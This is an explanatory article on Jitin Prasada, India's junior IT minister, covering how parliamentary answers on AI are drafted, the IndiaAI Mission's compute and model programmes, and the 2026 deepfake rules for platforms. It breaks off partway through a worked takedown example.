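# Jitin Prasada on the IndiaAI Mission, deepfake rules and India's AI governance

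## Jitin Prasada's office and how to read a minister's answers

Jitin Prasada is an Indian politician from Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Since June 2024 he has been Minister of State, a junior minister, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads the central government's work on artificial intelligence. He holds the same rank in the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a cabinet minister, heads MeitY. Many of the government's formal statements to Parliament on AI carry Prasada's name, and newspapers often report them as things he said. How far they can be treated as his own statements depends on what he has the power to decide and how the ministry prepares its answers.

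### Career

Prasada entered the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in 2004 as a member of the Congress party and won a second term in 2009. India Semiconductor Mission's *Our Ministers* lists his constituencies for those terms as Shahjahanpur and Dhaurahra, both in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. He was a Minister of State in Manmohan Singh's governments from April 2008 until Congress lost power in May 2014. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's official profile, *Jitin Prasada*, lists four ministries: steel, then petroleum and natural gas from May 2009, road transport and highways from January 2011, and human resource development, which covered education, from October 2012.

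The profile shows no office for the next seven years. Prasada left Congress for the BJP in 2021, and on 26 September of that year he became a cabinet minister in the Uttar Pradesh government, responsible for technical education. He moved to public works on 25 March 2022 and stayed there until June 2024. That summer he returned to the Lok Sabha as the member for Pilibhit, with a margin of more than 150,000 votes according to Business Standard's *Who is Jitin Prasada?*

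Sources differ by two days on when he started his present job. The official profile counts from 9 June 2024, when Modi's third government took office, while ThePrint's *Jitin Prasada takes charge as MoS IT* says he took charge at MeitY on 11 June. He still held both posts in September 2026, when he led India's delegation to a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina (Odisha Diary, *Union Minister of State Jitin Prasada participates in the G20 Innovation Ministers’*, 2026). By November there was talk of a reshuffle, but the Hindi-language outlet Patrika (2026), in a report on a meeting between Modi and his ministers, treated it as speculation and gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the likely time.

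Prasada came to MeitY with little background in digital policy but much experience as a junior minister, speaking in Parliament for ministries that someone else headed.

### What a Minister of State decides

Prasada is a Minister of State under two cabinet ministers, Vaishnaw at MeitY and Piyush Goyal at Commerce. Some Ministers of State hold "independent charge", which means they run a ministry with no cabinet minister above them. The portfolio list that the President of India (2024) issued in June 2024 gives Jayant Chaudhary independent charge of skill development, for example, but puts Prasada among the ordinary Ministers of State.

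The cabinet minister decides what the junior minister handles, usually in an office order. The best guide to how Vaishnaw divides the work is an order from another ministry he used to run, the Department of Telecommunications' *Allocation of work to Shri Devusinh Chauhan* (2021). He issued it within days of becoming Minister of Communications, and LatestLY covered it at the time in *Devusinh Chauhan to handle select unstarred Parliament questions on telecom*. Chauhan, the Minister of State, could settle most parliamentary questions that get only a written reply. He could also handle the ministry's promises to Parliament, the laying of reports and rules before it, the authentication of papers and anything about official languages. Vaishnaw could add to this list. All other files went through Chauhan to Vaishnaw for a final decision.

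The order still sent written questions "having policy implications" or touching sensitive issues to the cabinet minister, an exception that matters for AI. A Finance Ministry order that Taxscan reported has much the same structure, which suggests a government template more than a personal arrangement of Vaishnaw's. MeitY may divide questions between ministers somewhat differently.

A junior minister has even less control over legislation. Under the procedure in the Legislative Department's *Legislation* (2025), a chapter of the government's manual of parliamentary procedure, the ministry responsible for the subject works out what it wants and consults those affected. The Ministry of Law and Justice advises whether a new law is necessary and constitutional, and its draftsmen write the bill; the originating ministry "will not attempt a draft". The bill then goes to the Cabinet with a note on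 its need, scope and implications, and a minister can give notice to introduce it only after the Cabinet approves it. Prasada is not in the Cabinet. If he came to think India should have an AI law, he could argue for one inside the ministry, but others would make the decision.

The two ministers' public roles seem to largely fit this division. Vaishnaw presents new policy. In July 2026 he floated a pilot "data trust" at IIT Hyderabad, a store of Indian datasets for AI developers, as Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reported. In October he also responded to editors who worried that the data-protection rules would hamper journalism, according to Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns* (2026). But Vaishnaw has also run Railways and Information and Broadcasting since June 2024, when, as OrissaPOST noted, he kept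 the electronics portfolio alongside the other two. A minister with three ministries has good reason to delegate routine parliamentary work, and at MeitY Prasada handles it.

### How a question becomes an answer

Members of Parliament (MPs) can question any minister about the laws and policies in that minister's charge. PRS Legislative Research's *A Guide to Parliamentary Interventions Lok Sabha* distinguishes three kinds of question: starred, unstarred and short notice. A minister answers a starred question aloud in the House, and MPs may then ask follow-ups, known as supplementaries. An unstarred question gets a written reply, with no follow-ups. Short notice questions are for urgent matters, and a minister may decline to take one.

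Ministers answer most parliamentary questions in writing, and there are too many replies for them to write them all themselves. On one day in 2021, the Lok Sabha heard an oral reply to only one starred question before disruption stopped the sitting. Ministers then laid written replies to the other 19 starred questions and to 230 unstarred ones. The *List of Questions for Written Answers* (2021) for 29 July in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, has 160 questions, including MeitY's.

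Officials do this work, and the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Handling Parliamentary Matters* (2025) shows how. The circular applies only to that ministry, but it draws on the manual that all ministries share, so MeitY's routine is probably similar.

1. An MP sends in a question. The secretariat of the House forwards a provisional notice to the ministry, and may ask for facts before deciding whether to admit the question.
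2. The division that deals with the subject begins a draft at once and revises it when the printed list of questions appears. For a starred question it also prepares notes for the likely supplementaries.
3. The draft goes up through an official of joint secretary level to the ministry's Secretary, its most senior civil servant.
4. The Secretary passes starred questions to the cabinet minister and unstarred ones to the Minister of State, either of whom can change the text.
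5. Officials settle the Hindi version and upload both by five in the afternoon of the working day before the answer is due.

Two of the circular's instructions to drafters explain much about the final answers. The joint secretary must make sure that a new answer does not contradict earlier ones unless the facts have changed, and the safest way to do that is to copy the earlier answers. Drafters must also avoid language that the House could take for an "assurance", which is a ministerial promise that a parliamentary committee tracks. The ministry must fulfil an assurance within three months or ask for more time. A date for a new regulator would count as an assurance, but a list of things already done would not.

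As under the Labour Ministry's rule, Vaishnaw usually signs the answers to starred questions and Prasada signs those to unstarred ones. There are exceptions because Ministers of State also stand in for their seniors in the House. In Lok Sabha's *Laid the Statement regarding Status of implementation of the recommendations*, Prasada's predecessor Rajeev Chandrasekhar lays a MeitY statement "on behalf of" Vaishnaw.

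In the Centre for Responsible AI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, Anand R., Nidan Basheer and Omir Kumar counted about 80 to 100 questions on AI in Parliament's winter session of 25 November to 20 December 2024. They searched both Houses' websites for terms such as "Artificial Intelligence", "Machine Learning" and "IndiaAI Mission", and read through the printed lists of questions. The count is approximate and covers every ministry, including railways, which was asked about elephants near the tracks, and law, which was asked about translating judgments. It is small compared with the 250 questions that the Lok Sabha alone can list for one day. MeitY received the questions on whether and how to regulate AI, and one of those shows how the drafting rules work in practice.

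### Question 2142

On 13 December 2024 the ministry replied to a four-part unstarred question from Dola Sen, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Dedicated Regulatory Authority for AI* (2024) contains both the question and the reply. Sen first asked whether the government planned a dedicated regulatory authority for AI, including generative models such as ChatGPT. She then asked for its framework and a timeline or, "if not, the reasons therefor". Third, she asked whether the government had formulated any laws on the ethical use of AI, especially on transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, and fourth, she again asked for details or reasons.

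The reply, under Prasada's name, answers all four parts together and runs to seven pages with its appendices. It opens with the slogan "AI for All" and the Prime Minister's vision of democratising technology. It then says India ranks among the top four countries in a Stanford University index built on 42 indicators, and first on the software platform GitHub with 24% of all projects. One sentence acknowledges that AI carries risks. After a passage on jobs and skills, the reply describes each pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and includes details such as the 19 companies that had bid to supply computing power. It covers doctoral scholarships and a scheme for school pupils. It describes eight research projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and the auditing of algorithms three times, the last time in an appendix. Then it turns to India's part in the Global Partnership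 on AI, the G20, the United Nations and the Hiroshima AI Process.

In its answer, the ministry does not say whether India will have an AI regulator. It uses the word "regulatory" once, when paraphrasing a G20 declaration in favour of a "pro-innovation" approach. It also names no law, which is odder because the Centre for Responsible AI found that MeitY cited the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 in other replies that session, when MPs asked about privacy. The ministry also told Parliament about an advisory group, under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, that was developing a framework for responsible AI. The reply to Sen mentions neither the Act nor the group, though either would have partly answered her.

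The omission probably happened because officials reused approved paragraphs and nobody higher up had a reason to ask for a plainer answer. The reply describes the eight projects three times, which looks more like assembly from stock text than careful evasion. Its opening paragraphs appeared again a week later, almost word for word, in the answer to another question. Still, the ministry had an incentive to avoid the question deliberately, because a yes with a timeline would have created an assurance and a no would have obliged it to give the reasons Sen had asked for. The reply does not meet the Labour Ministry's own rule that an answer should be "specific and complete" and deal with each part of the question.

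The government most likely had no plan for a dedicated regulator in December 2024, since a ministry with such a plan would hardly have written a seven-page reply without hinting at it. But this is an inference from silence, and it would be wrong to quote the reply as a refusal.

It is even harder to tell what part Prasada played in the answer. A question about a new regulator plainly has policy implications, and under the 2021 telecommunications order such a file would have gone on to the cabinet minister. Either MeitY lets its Minister of State clear more than that order allowed, or Vaishnaw approved an answer that carries Prasada's name, and the printed text doesn't show which.

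### The government's view and Prasada's own

A written answer is good evidence of the government's position, because senior officials have checked it against the ministry's earlier statements, a minister has approved it, and the ministry will have to stay consistent with it later. It is weak evidence of what Prasada himself believes, since he may have changed little or nothing in the draft and could not have used it to disagree with Vaishnaw.

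News reports sometimes attribute a ministry's reply to the government and sometimes to the minister. On 29 July 2026, the news agency ANI covered a MeitY reply on the legal position of chatbots. Its report, *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), had "Govt says" in the headline. A day later, ANI covered another MeitY reply, on cyberattacks that use AI, in *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), with "says MoS Jitin Prasada" in the headline. The difference is in how the headlines were written, and a reader who collected only the second kind would mistake the ministry's positions on network security for Prasada's own opinions.

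Speeches are a somewhat better source, because a speaker has more room to choose what to stress, and an interview or panel can draw out a remark that no official drafted. The improvement is modest, since ministers speak for the government at public events as they do in Parliament. At a technology summit in New Delhi in June 2026, Prasada told the audience that "the Government remains committed to fostering an enabling ecosystem", a sentence that would fit any of the ministry's written answers. Prokerala's *India creating future-ready digital economy* (2026) quotes it beside remarks by MeitY's Secretary, S. Krishnan, and their outlooks are hard to tell apart. The most telling material is what Prasada returns to unprompted, or puts in terms that the ministry's stock paragraphs do not use.

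## Wider access to AI: computing power, Indian models, jobs and the 2026 summit

Prasada does return to the idea of access. The slogan "AI for All" opens three written answers issued under his name within eight weeks: the reply to Dola Sen and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) and *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025). In each, officials explain this promise to "democratise" technology only as making sure that AI benefits all sectors of society. Prasada was sharper at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, where he said the objective was "not to keep advanced technology in the hands of a few", as IANS's *India Summit a 'Mahakumbh' for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Modi had made much the same complaint to G20 leaders three months earlier, warning that opportunities and resources were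 "becoming increasingly concentrated in a few hands", according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025).

In practice the government offers the cheap computing power, data and training that a student or small company needs to build with AI. "Democratising" AI can also mean giving the public a say in how companies and the state use it, such as whether a welfare office may screen claims with an algorithm and how a rejected claimant can object. Prasada doesn't use the word that way. India could rent a GPU to every startup that asked without helping that claimant. The government does fund one small project with this second aim, ParakhAI, a toolkit for involving citizens in auditing algorithms.

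The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 for five years. Its seven pillars are computing capacity (Rs 4,563 crore, or 44% of the money), an Innovation Centre that backs Indian models (Rs 1,971 crore), startup financing (Rs 1,943 crore), skills (Rs 883 crore), application development (Rs 689 crore), a datasets platform (Rs 200 crore, or about 2%) and Safe and Trusted AI (Rs 20 crore).

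### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,231

The first target was 10,000 or more GPUs, far more than the 656 that two existing public machines for AI research, AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI, had between them. Bidding had closed only three weeks before the ministry answered Rajani Patil, a member of the Rajya Sabha, on 20 December 2024. Patil had also asked how much of the money each pillar had used, and the ministry gave the allocations but no spending figures.

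The number of GPUs then rose quickly. By 7 February 2025 bidders had offered 18,693. In July, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that 14 providers had brought in 34,381, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Prasada put the number at over 38,000 that December, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI strategy reflects PM Modi's vision of democratising technology* (2025). On 25 March 2026 he gave the Lok Sabha a figure of 38,231 GPUs, at about Rs 65 per GPU per hour.

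At Rs 65 an hour, running 1,000 GPUs for 30 days (720,000 GPU hours) costs Rs 4.68 crore. Private cloud companies bid to supply the chips, which the Mission does not own, and the government pays part of each approved user's bill. After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so the same month would cost about Rs 8.3 crore without the subsidy.

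The Rs 65 average covers very different chips. A team training a large model would probably want Nvidia's H100, which Vaishnaw priced at Rs 92 an hour in July 2025. At that rate, running 1,000 of them for a month would cost about Rs 6.6 crore. In a reply covered by Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*, the ministry said Rs 65 was roughly a third of the global average, which implies a world price near Rs 195. If so, competitive bidding accounts for more of the saving than the subsidy does, though both averages depend on which chips they include.

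Prasada's March reply also broke down the 190 projects that the Mission had approved. IANS listed 78 from government entities, 46 from startups and other small firms, 30 from early-stage startups, 27 from academics and researchers, five from students and four from early-stage researchers. Government bodies are the largest group, with 41% of projects, although ministers usually describe the facility as a service for startups and academia. Startups and small firms together account for 76 projects. The breakdown is by number of projects rather than computing hours, so one startup training a model could use more computing time than dozens of other projects.

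### Onboarded, installed, used

An "onboarded" GPU is one that a provider has agreed to supply, and it may not be running yet. In mid-June 2025 providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved in the first two rounds, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Two large bidders, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none, but pointed out that their deadline was 7 August. Vaishnaw gave his figure of 34,381 about five weeks after that count.

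Use of the GPUs is harder to measure. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw, in a written reply to the Lok Sabha on 22 July 2026, said the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU hours for 237 projects. Prasada gave the same figures two weeks later, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole facility, running continuously, would produce that many GPU hours in about ten days. Divided equally, they would give each project 55 GPUs for a month.

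Ten days is probably too low, because the total that ministers gave Parliament, 93 lakh hours, seems to leave out at least some of the companies building large models. Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, received 4,096 H100s for a project costing Rs 246.71 crore. veda.ng, a personal website that draws on press reports, gives the period as six months. That is consistent with the project's cost, which would cover about 176 lakh hours at the H100's lowest-bid price of around Rs 140 an hour, or 4,096 chips for 179 days. Sarvam's allocation alone would then be nearly twice the ministers' total. Outlook Business expected three other startups to get comparable allocations. If they did, the four allocations and the ministers' total would together equal about 87 days of the full facility, which has been near its present size since December 2025. These are sanctioned hours, which companies are permitted to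 use but may not have used.

A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government is therefore likely to encourage providers to sell capacity worldwide at commercial rates, as the industry had asked. It has also changed the terms for a new round of 10,000 GPUs, and will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to applicants as they apply.

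This moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state. At the earlier average of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, renting 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the budget of the entire compute pillar. The government must therefore be planning to buy fewer hours, pay less, recover much of the cost from users or find more money. The weak demand also weakens the simplest argument for the programme, that high prices kept Indians from building AI. A low price helps only a team that already has data, engineers and an approved project.

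### Indian models and Indian data

The Innovation Centre pays for models built in India, and applicants keep the intellectual property. In the February 2025 answer, the ministry defined sovereign AI as "a nation's ability to independently develop and manage AI technologies", to keep control of its data, protect privacy and meet local needs. It had only called for proposals by then. It had chosen 12 organisations and consortia by December 2025, and 20 proposals by August 2026, 12 for large models and eight for small language models.

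Sarvam has launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a product called Indus. Gnani.AI has released a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has released one that generates video. BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, has released Param2, which handles 22 Indian languages. The Department of Science and Technology had sanctioned Rs 235 crore for BharatGen, in addition to the Mission's funding.

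Published accounts of the subsidy are inconsistent. Outlook Business reported that model builders get all their computing free while other users get 40% off, but its figures for Sarvam, a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on Rs 246.71 crore, work out at 40%. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government is to receive 1–2% of the company in return, through instruments that convert into shares, and put the company's value at $1.5 billion.

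These models are Indian in design and ownership, but they are trained and run on foreign chips. Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google supply the Mission's hardware. The Tata group's semiconductor plant in Gujarat will make chips with features of 28 to 110 nanometres, far coarser than those on a leading GPU, and the RISC-V processors that the government is funding are still in development. Parliament has also heard little about the models' quality. The answers it receives list launches, which don't show how well a model works or how many people use it.

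The datasets platform, AIKosh, was a plan in December 2024 and is now a working site. It collects data from government and other sources, and held more than 3,000 datasets and 243 models by July 2025, according to veda.ng. A year later, Vaishnaw was still looking for ways to widen access to good Indian data. At IIT Hyderabad he raised the idea of a pilot "data trust", which industry had suggested, Prokerala reported. The trust would hold data for particular sectors under set rules for its use.

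Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the government is wrong to put computing power ahead of data. He compares computing power to a stove and data to ingredients. He says competition among global companies makes computing cheaper every year whether India pays or not, so a subsidy mostly gets India computing power a few years sooner, on chips that are soon out of date. He sees India's real advantage as its languages, with 22 listed in the constitution and hundreds of others. Prasada would accept part of this, since he called data the "fuel" of AI in his February speech.

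Sahdev makes a strong case about priorities but a weaker one about who owns the chips. He describes India as buying a perishable good, but in the first rounds private providers bought the chips and bore the loss as they aged. The five-year purchases in the new round make his objection more apt than it was when he wrote in August. Even so, a startup that needs to train a model this year gains little from cheaper computing in 2030. The lack of demand for GPUs, however, is what one would expect if another input, such as data, were scarcer. Budget shares alone can't settle the question of priorities, because much of the work of opening public data involves permissions and formats, which cost less than chips.

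### Jobs and training

In its reply to Dola Sen, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology described AI as a tool for "augmenting capability" that would create jobs in fields "like data science, data curation, etc." It said workers would need retraining to gain new skills. It did not estimate how many jobs AI would create or remove.

FutureSkills PRIME, an online platform that MeitY runs with the industry body NASSCOM to retrain IT professionals, had 8.65 lakh people "enrolled/trained" by December 2024, including 3.20 lakh in AI or big data courses. These totals combine people who only signed up with people who finished. By July 2026, more than 26.5 lakh people had completed a separate course, YUVA AI for All.

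The more intensive programmes are much smaller. The Mission has set up 27 Data and AI Labs, which offer foundation-level courses in smaller cities. By July 2026 they had trained just over 2,500 students, an average of fewer than 100 per lab, and another 188 labs were to follow. In December 2025 Prasada said the Mission aimed to support 500 doctoral scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. According to IANS's report of his March reply, the government was already "supporting" those numbers. But in July Vaishnaw said 686 fellowships had been awarded, about 5% of the 13,500 planned, so the full number is still a target.

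Goldman Sachs published estimates for India in July 2026 that allow a partial test of the ministry's claim. The bank estimated that 8–12% of non-agricultural jobs were at risk of being replaced by generative AI, 42–48% were likely to benefit from it and the rest would be unaffected, according to Rediff's *How Generative AI Will Reshape India's Job Market* (2026). It also expected AI to raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points over a decade. The bank thought AI was more likely to move workers between occupations than to cause widespread job losses, according to ANI's *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs* (2026).

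That supports the first half of the ministry's argument, since the jobs AI would help outnumber those it threatens by about four to one. The second half has less support. Goldman's economist Santanu Sengupta based his optimism on the large share of Indians in physical work, and saw the danger in IT and call centres, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Unlikely To Cause Widespread Job Losses In India*. Vaishnaw says the IT sector employs 60 lakh people and earns $300 billion a year. So AI threatens the kind of office job that training usually leads to, and India is protected largely because so many people do physical work instead.

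Retraining may still be the right response, and FutureSkills PRIME at least aims at the right industry. But enrolment figures are not enough to test the ministry's claim. That would require data on how many trainees found or kept work, what they were paid, and how they fared compared with similar workers who took no course. Goldman's forecast is also limited because it comes from a single bank, and it would need revising if AI came to do many more office tasks than the 9–17% of all non-farm tasks it assumed.

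### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Prasada took the same ideas abroad before the summit, speaking on 16 December 2025 at an event that India and France held at the United Nations in New York. He said the global AI summits had moved from "risk-focused gatherings" at Bletchley Park to ethics and inclusion in Seoul, and then to putting agreed principles into practice in Paris, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Shri Jitin Prasada, Union Minister of State addresses and event* (2025). He said New Delhi would focus on impact, and its success would be measured by the lives it improved rather than the number of declarations it produced.

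At the summit two months later, he called it a "Mahakumbh" for AI, after the vast Hindu pilgrimage. In a session titled "From AI User to Creator", he said India had already made that shift. He asked policymakers to consider uses suited to particular sectors and regions as well as large language models, because the Global South wanted solutions that changed lives more than it wanted theoretical debates. Outside the hall he told ANI that this was "AI not only for India but for the whole world", and that India would be "that service provider for the whole world", as Lokmat Times' *AI not only for India but for the whole world* (2026) reported. The two ambitions are slightly at odds. A creator owns the models that others use, whereas India's IT industry has been a service provider for decades, and Goldman thinks that business is the most exposed.

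Prasada's history of the summits plays down how much they dealt with safety. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models, which "ethics and inclusion" doesn't describe well. Measuring success by lives improved is also lopsided, because it counts benefits people can already see but not disasters prevented. Prevention often depends on agreements between governments, such as the declarations Prasada wanted to count for less.

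The organisers had not dropped safety, since Safe and Trusted AI was one of the summit's seven working groups. There is also a fair case for India's emphasis on access, because a country whose people mostly use other countries' models has reason to fear being left out as well as being harmed. But there is little early evidence that the summit met Prasada's own standard, which was its effect on people's lives. When the ministry reported the summit's results to the Rajya Sabha, it cited potential investments of more than $250 billion.

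### Chapel Hill

Prasada next led an Indian delegation on AI at the G20 Innovation Ministerial of 1–2 September 2026. The American hosts pressed members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The ministers agreed on a six-pillar statement and a set of "Carolina Principles". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) summarised the principles as investing in basic research, helping inventions reach the market and enabling "trusted" adoption. In the full text, the G20 (2026) ministers favoured applying existing sector-specific rules first and keeping new regulation for problems those rules cannot address.

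On jobs, they came very close to MeitY's 2024 position, calling AI "a powerful tool for augmentation" and promising reskilling. Many governments backed the text, so the similarity probably reflects how common that view is more than any Indian influence. They differed from New Delhi on access. They encouraged members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models and expected consumers to choose among them in a free market, whereas the IndiaAI Mission assumes that the market alone won't give Indian startups and universities enough access.

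Prasada also held separate meetings, which TelecomTalk described from the ministry's release. He discussed chips, AI and data centres with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and sought more American investment in India's semiconductor programme. According to the release, he also proposed a "shared mechanism for safeguards for AI". The state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported instead that he "shared a mechanism", which would mean that India already had one to present. IANS (2026) reported that Lutnick afterwards spoke of the two countries trying "to build that AI stack together", a stack being the layers of technology from chips to applications. A joint stack could give Indians better tools sooner, but it fits poorly with the ministry's definition of sovereign AI as something a nation develops independently.

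Prasada offered India Stack, the country's public digital systems for services such as identity and payments, to the African Union's commissioner for science and technology. This was his most concrete offer to the developing world at Chapel Hill, though India Stack is not itself AI. He also met Tom Brown, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and they discussed working together on benchmarks for the Indian context. Such benchmarks could measure how well any model, Indian or American, works in India's languages. The government's lists of launched models do not include that information.

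## Deepfakes, misinformation and the duties of online platforms

Wider access to AI also gives more people the tools to fake a face or a voice. A deepfake is a realistic recording or picture made or altered with AI, usually to show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. India's first binding obligations specific to AI concern deepfakes, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

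Deepfakes cause different kinds of harm, as the Indian cases in Outlook Business' *Govt Tightens Grip on Deepfakes, Drafts Rules for AI Transparency* show. In June 2025, fraudsters used fake videos of the Infosys co-founder N. R. Narayana Murthy to take Rs 35 lakh from a 79-year-old in Bengaluru. In October 2023, a pornographic clip put the face of the actor Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. In a fake video from the 2024 election, Manish Tewari, an MP from the Congress party, appeared to give inflammatory speeches in Haryanvi, although he doesn't speak it. The fraud and the election video worked only on people who believed them, but the clip of Mandanna would have done harm even if every viewer had known it was fake.

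### From existing law to new rules

On 31 July 2024, seven weeks into the job, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that MeitY was consulting on changes to existing law and on the need for new legislation on deepfakes (Nagar, 2024, *Govt consulting stakeholders on framing fresh legislation to combat deepfake menace*). MeitY had already sent platforms advisories in November and December 2023 and March 2024. In January 2024, Prasada's predecessor, Chandrasekhar, had promised new rules because advisories were not working.

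Four months later, Iranna Kadadi, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked which legislative or regulatory frameworks the government was considering. The reply under Prasada's name, MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), no longer mentions new legislation and lists only measures already in force. The IT Act punishes identity theft (section 66C), cheating by personation (66D), violation of privacy (66E) and obscene material (67), whether or not the offender used AI. The IT Rules, 2021, which the ministry made under that Act, required platforms to act on complaints about misleading content.

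This argument works well for punishing offenders. Someone who clones a voice to swindle a pensioner commits the same offence as someone who imitates it over the phone. But it does not require platforms to look for deepfakes or label them. The reply also called deepfakes "another form of misinformation". That description fits the fake election speech but not the clip of Mandanna, which harmed her privacy and dignity.

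In an answer on 8 August 2025, Prasada described the harm better, as a threat to a person's "dignity, reputation, and right to privacy", according to Lokmat Times' *India is well-equipped to tackle evolving online harms and cyber crimes* (2025). He again relied on existing law, this time also citing the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which penalises misuse of personal data, and the new criminal code. On 22 October, MeitY published draft rules on deepfakes. Officials were probably already working on them in August, so the two answers are better evidence of what the ministry was ready to announce than of whether it thought existing law was enough.

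### What the law covers

The final rules are MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which the ministry notified on 10 February 2026 and brought into force on 20 February. A joint secretary, Ajit Kumar, signed them, and Prasada's visible part has been to explain them to Parliament. They use the term "synthetically generated information" for material that meets four conditions:

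- It is audio, visual or audio-visual.
- Someone has "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" it using a computer.
- It "appears to be real, authentic or true".
- It depicts a person or event in a way that is, or that people are likely to perceive as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

Three exclusions apply. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction or compression, that does not materially alter or misrepresent the original. The second covers good-faith work on documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical examples, as long as no false document results. The third covers using a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability without changing any material part.

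The rules clearly cover a cloned voice used for fraud. The ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, gives voice cloning as an example. Labelling the recording would not make it lawful, because the rules ban depictions of a real person's voice that are likely to deceive. But the rules bind online services, not a fraudster running free software on a laptop. Police would have to pursue that person for cheating by personation.

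A colour-corrected photograph, such as a dim wedding picture that has been brightened, normally falls under the editing exclusion. The exclusion would no longer apply if the edit misrepresented the scene, for example by tinting a clean river brown to accuse a factory of pollution.

Labelled satire is a harder case because no exclusion mentions satire or parody. A crude cartoon isn't realistic enough to count as synthetic material. A lifelike video of a minister singing about potholes probably does count, even with a label, because the rules still treat labelled material as synthetic. The video should be lawful if the label keeps it from deceiving people, though another user may crop the label out. The rules also ban "vulgar" or "indecent" synthetic material whether or not it deceives anyone, so a label would not protect a rude joke.

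The ministry's questions and answers confirm that the definition excludes text, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes*. Yet Prasada's answer of 6 August 2026 still referred to synthetic "audio, video and text", IANS reported in *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*. The same phrase appeared in the answer a year earlier, before the new definition existed.

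### What platforms must do

A service that lets people make or share synthetic material must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop unlawful synthetic material. This includes child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other obscene content, false documents, material on obtaining or making explosives and arms, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. The rules ban non-consensual intimate images whether or not anyone believes they are real, so they do not treat all deepfakes as misinformation.

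Other synthetic material must carry a prominent label or, if it is audio, open with a spoken notice. The service that made the material must also embed permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) with a unique identifier that traces the material to that service. It must not offer users a way to remove the label, notice or metadata. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask each uploader whether the material is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and apply any required label before publication.

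The ministry also shortened the time limits for removing content and settling complaints:

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another request to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
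| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A platform that neglects these duties loses safe harbour, its exemption from liability for what users post. It can then be prosecuted or sued over that content, and any fine or damages would depend on what a court decides.

The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), was mostly about labelling. It covered any computer-made "information" that reasonably appeared authentic, with no exclusions. A label had to fill at least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of an audio clip. On a video 1,080 pixels tall, a full-width label would have been 108 pixels high. The final rules require only that the label be prominent, but they require both a label and metadata, where the draft accepted either.

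The draft did not list banned synthetic material or change any deadlines. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* reported a complaint from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that the ministry had added sweeping prohibitions after the consultation. The complaint is fair as a point about process, because platforms and the public could comment on the size of a label but had no chance to comment on a three-hour deadline.

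### A fake video from upload to removal

In August 2025 a fake video on Instagram showed the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promoting a scheme that would turn Rs 21,000 into as much as Rs 60,000 a day. Suppose a fraudster uploads a new version today. The platform asks whether it is synthetic, and the fraudster says no. If the platform's tools detect the fake, the platform must block it, because labels are only for lawful material. Suppose the tools miss it and the video goes live at 9:00.

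1. At 11:00 Sitharaman's office complains of impersonation to the platform's grievance officer. The platform has until 13:00 to act.
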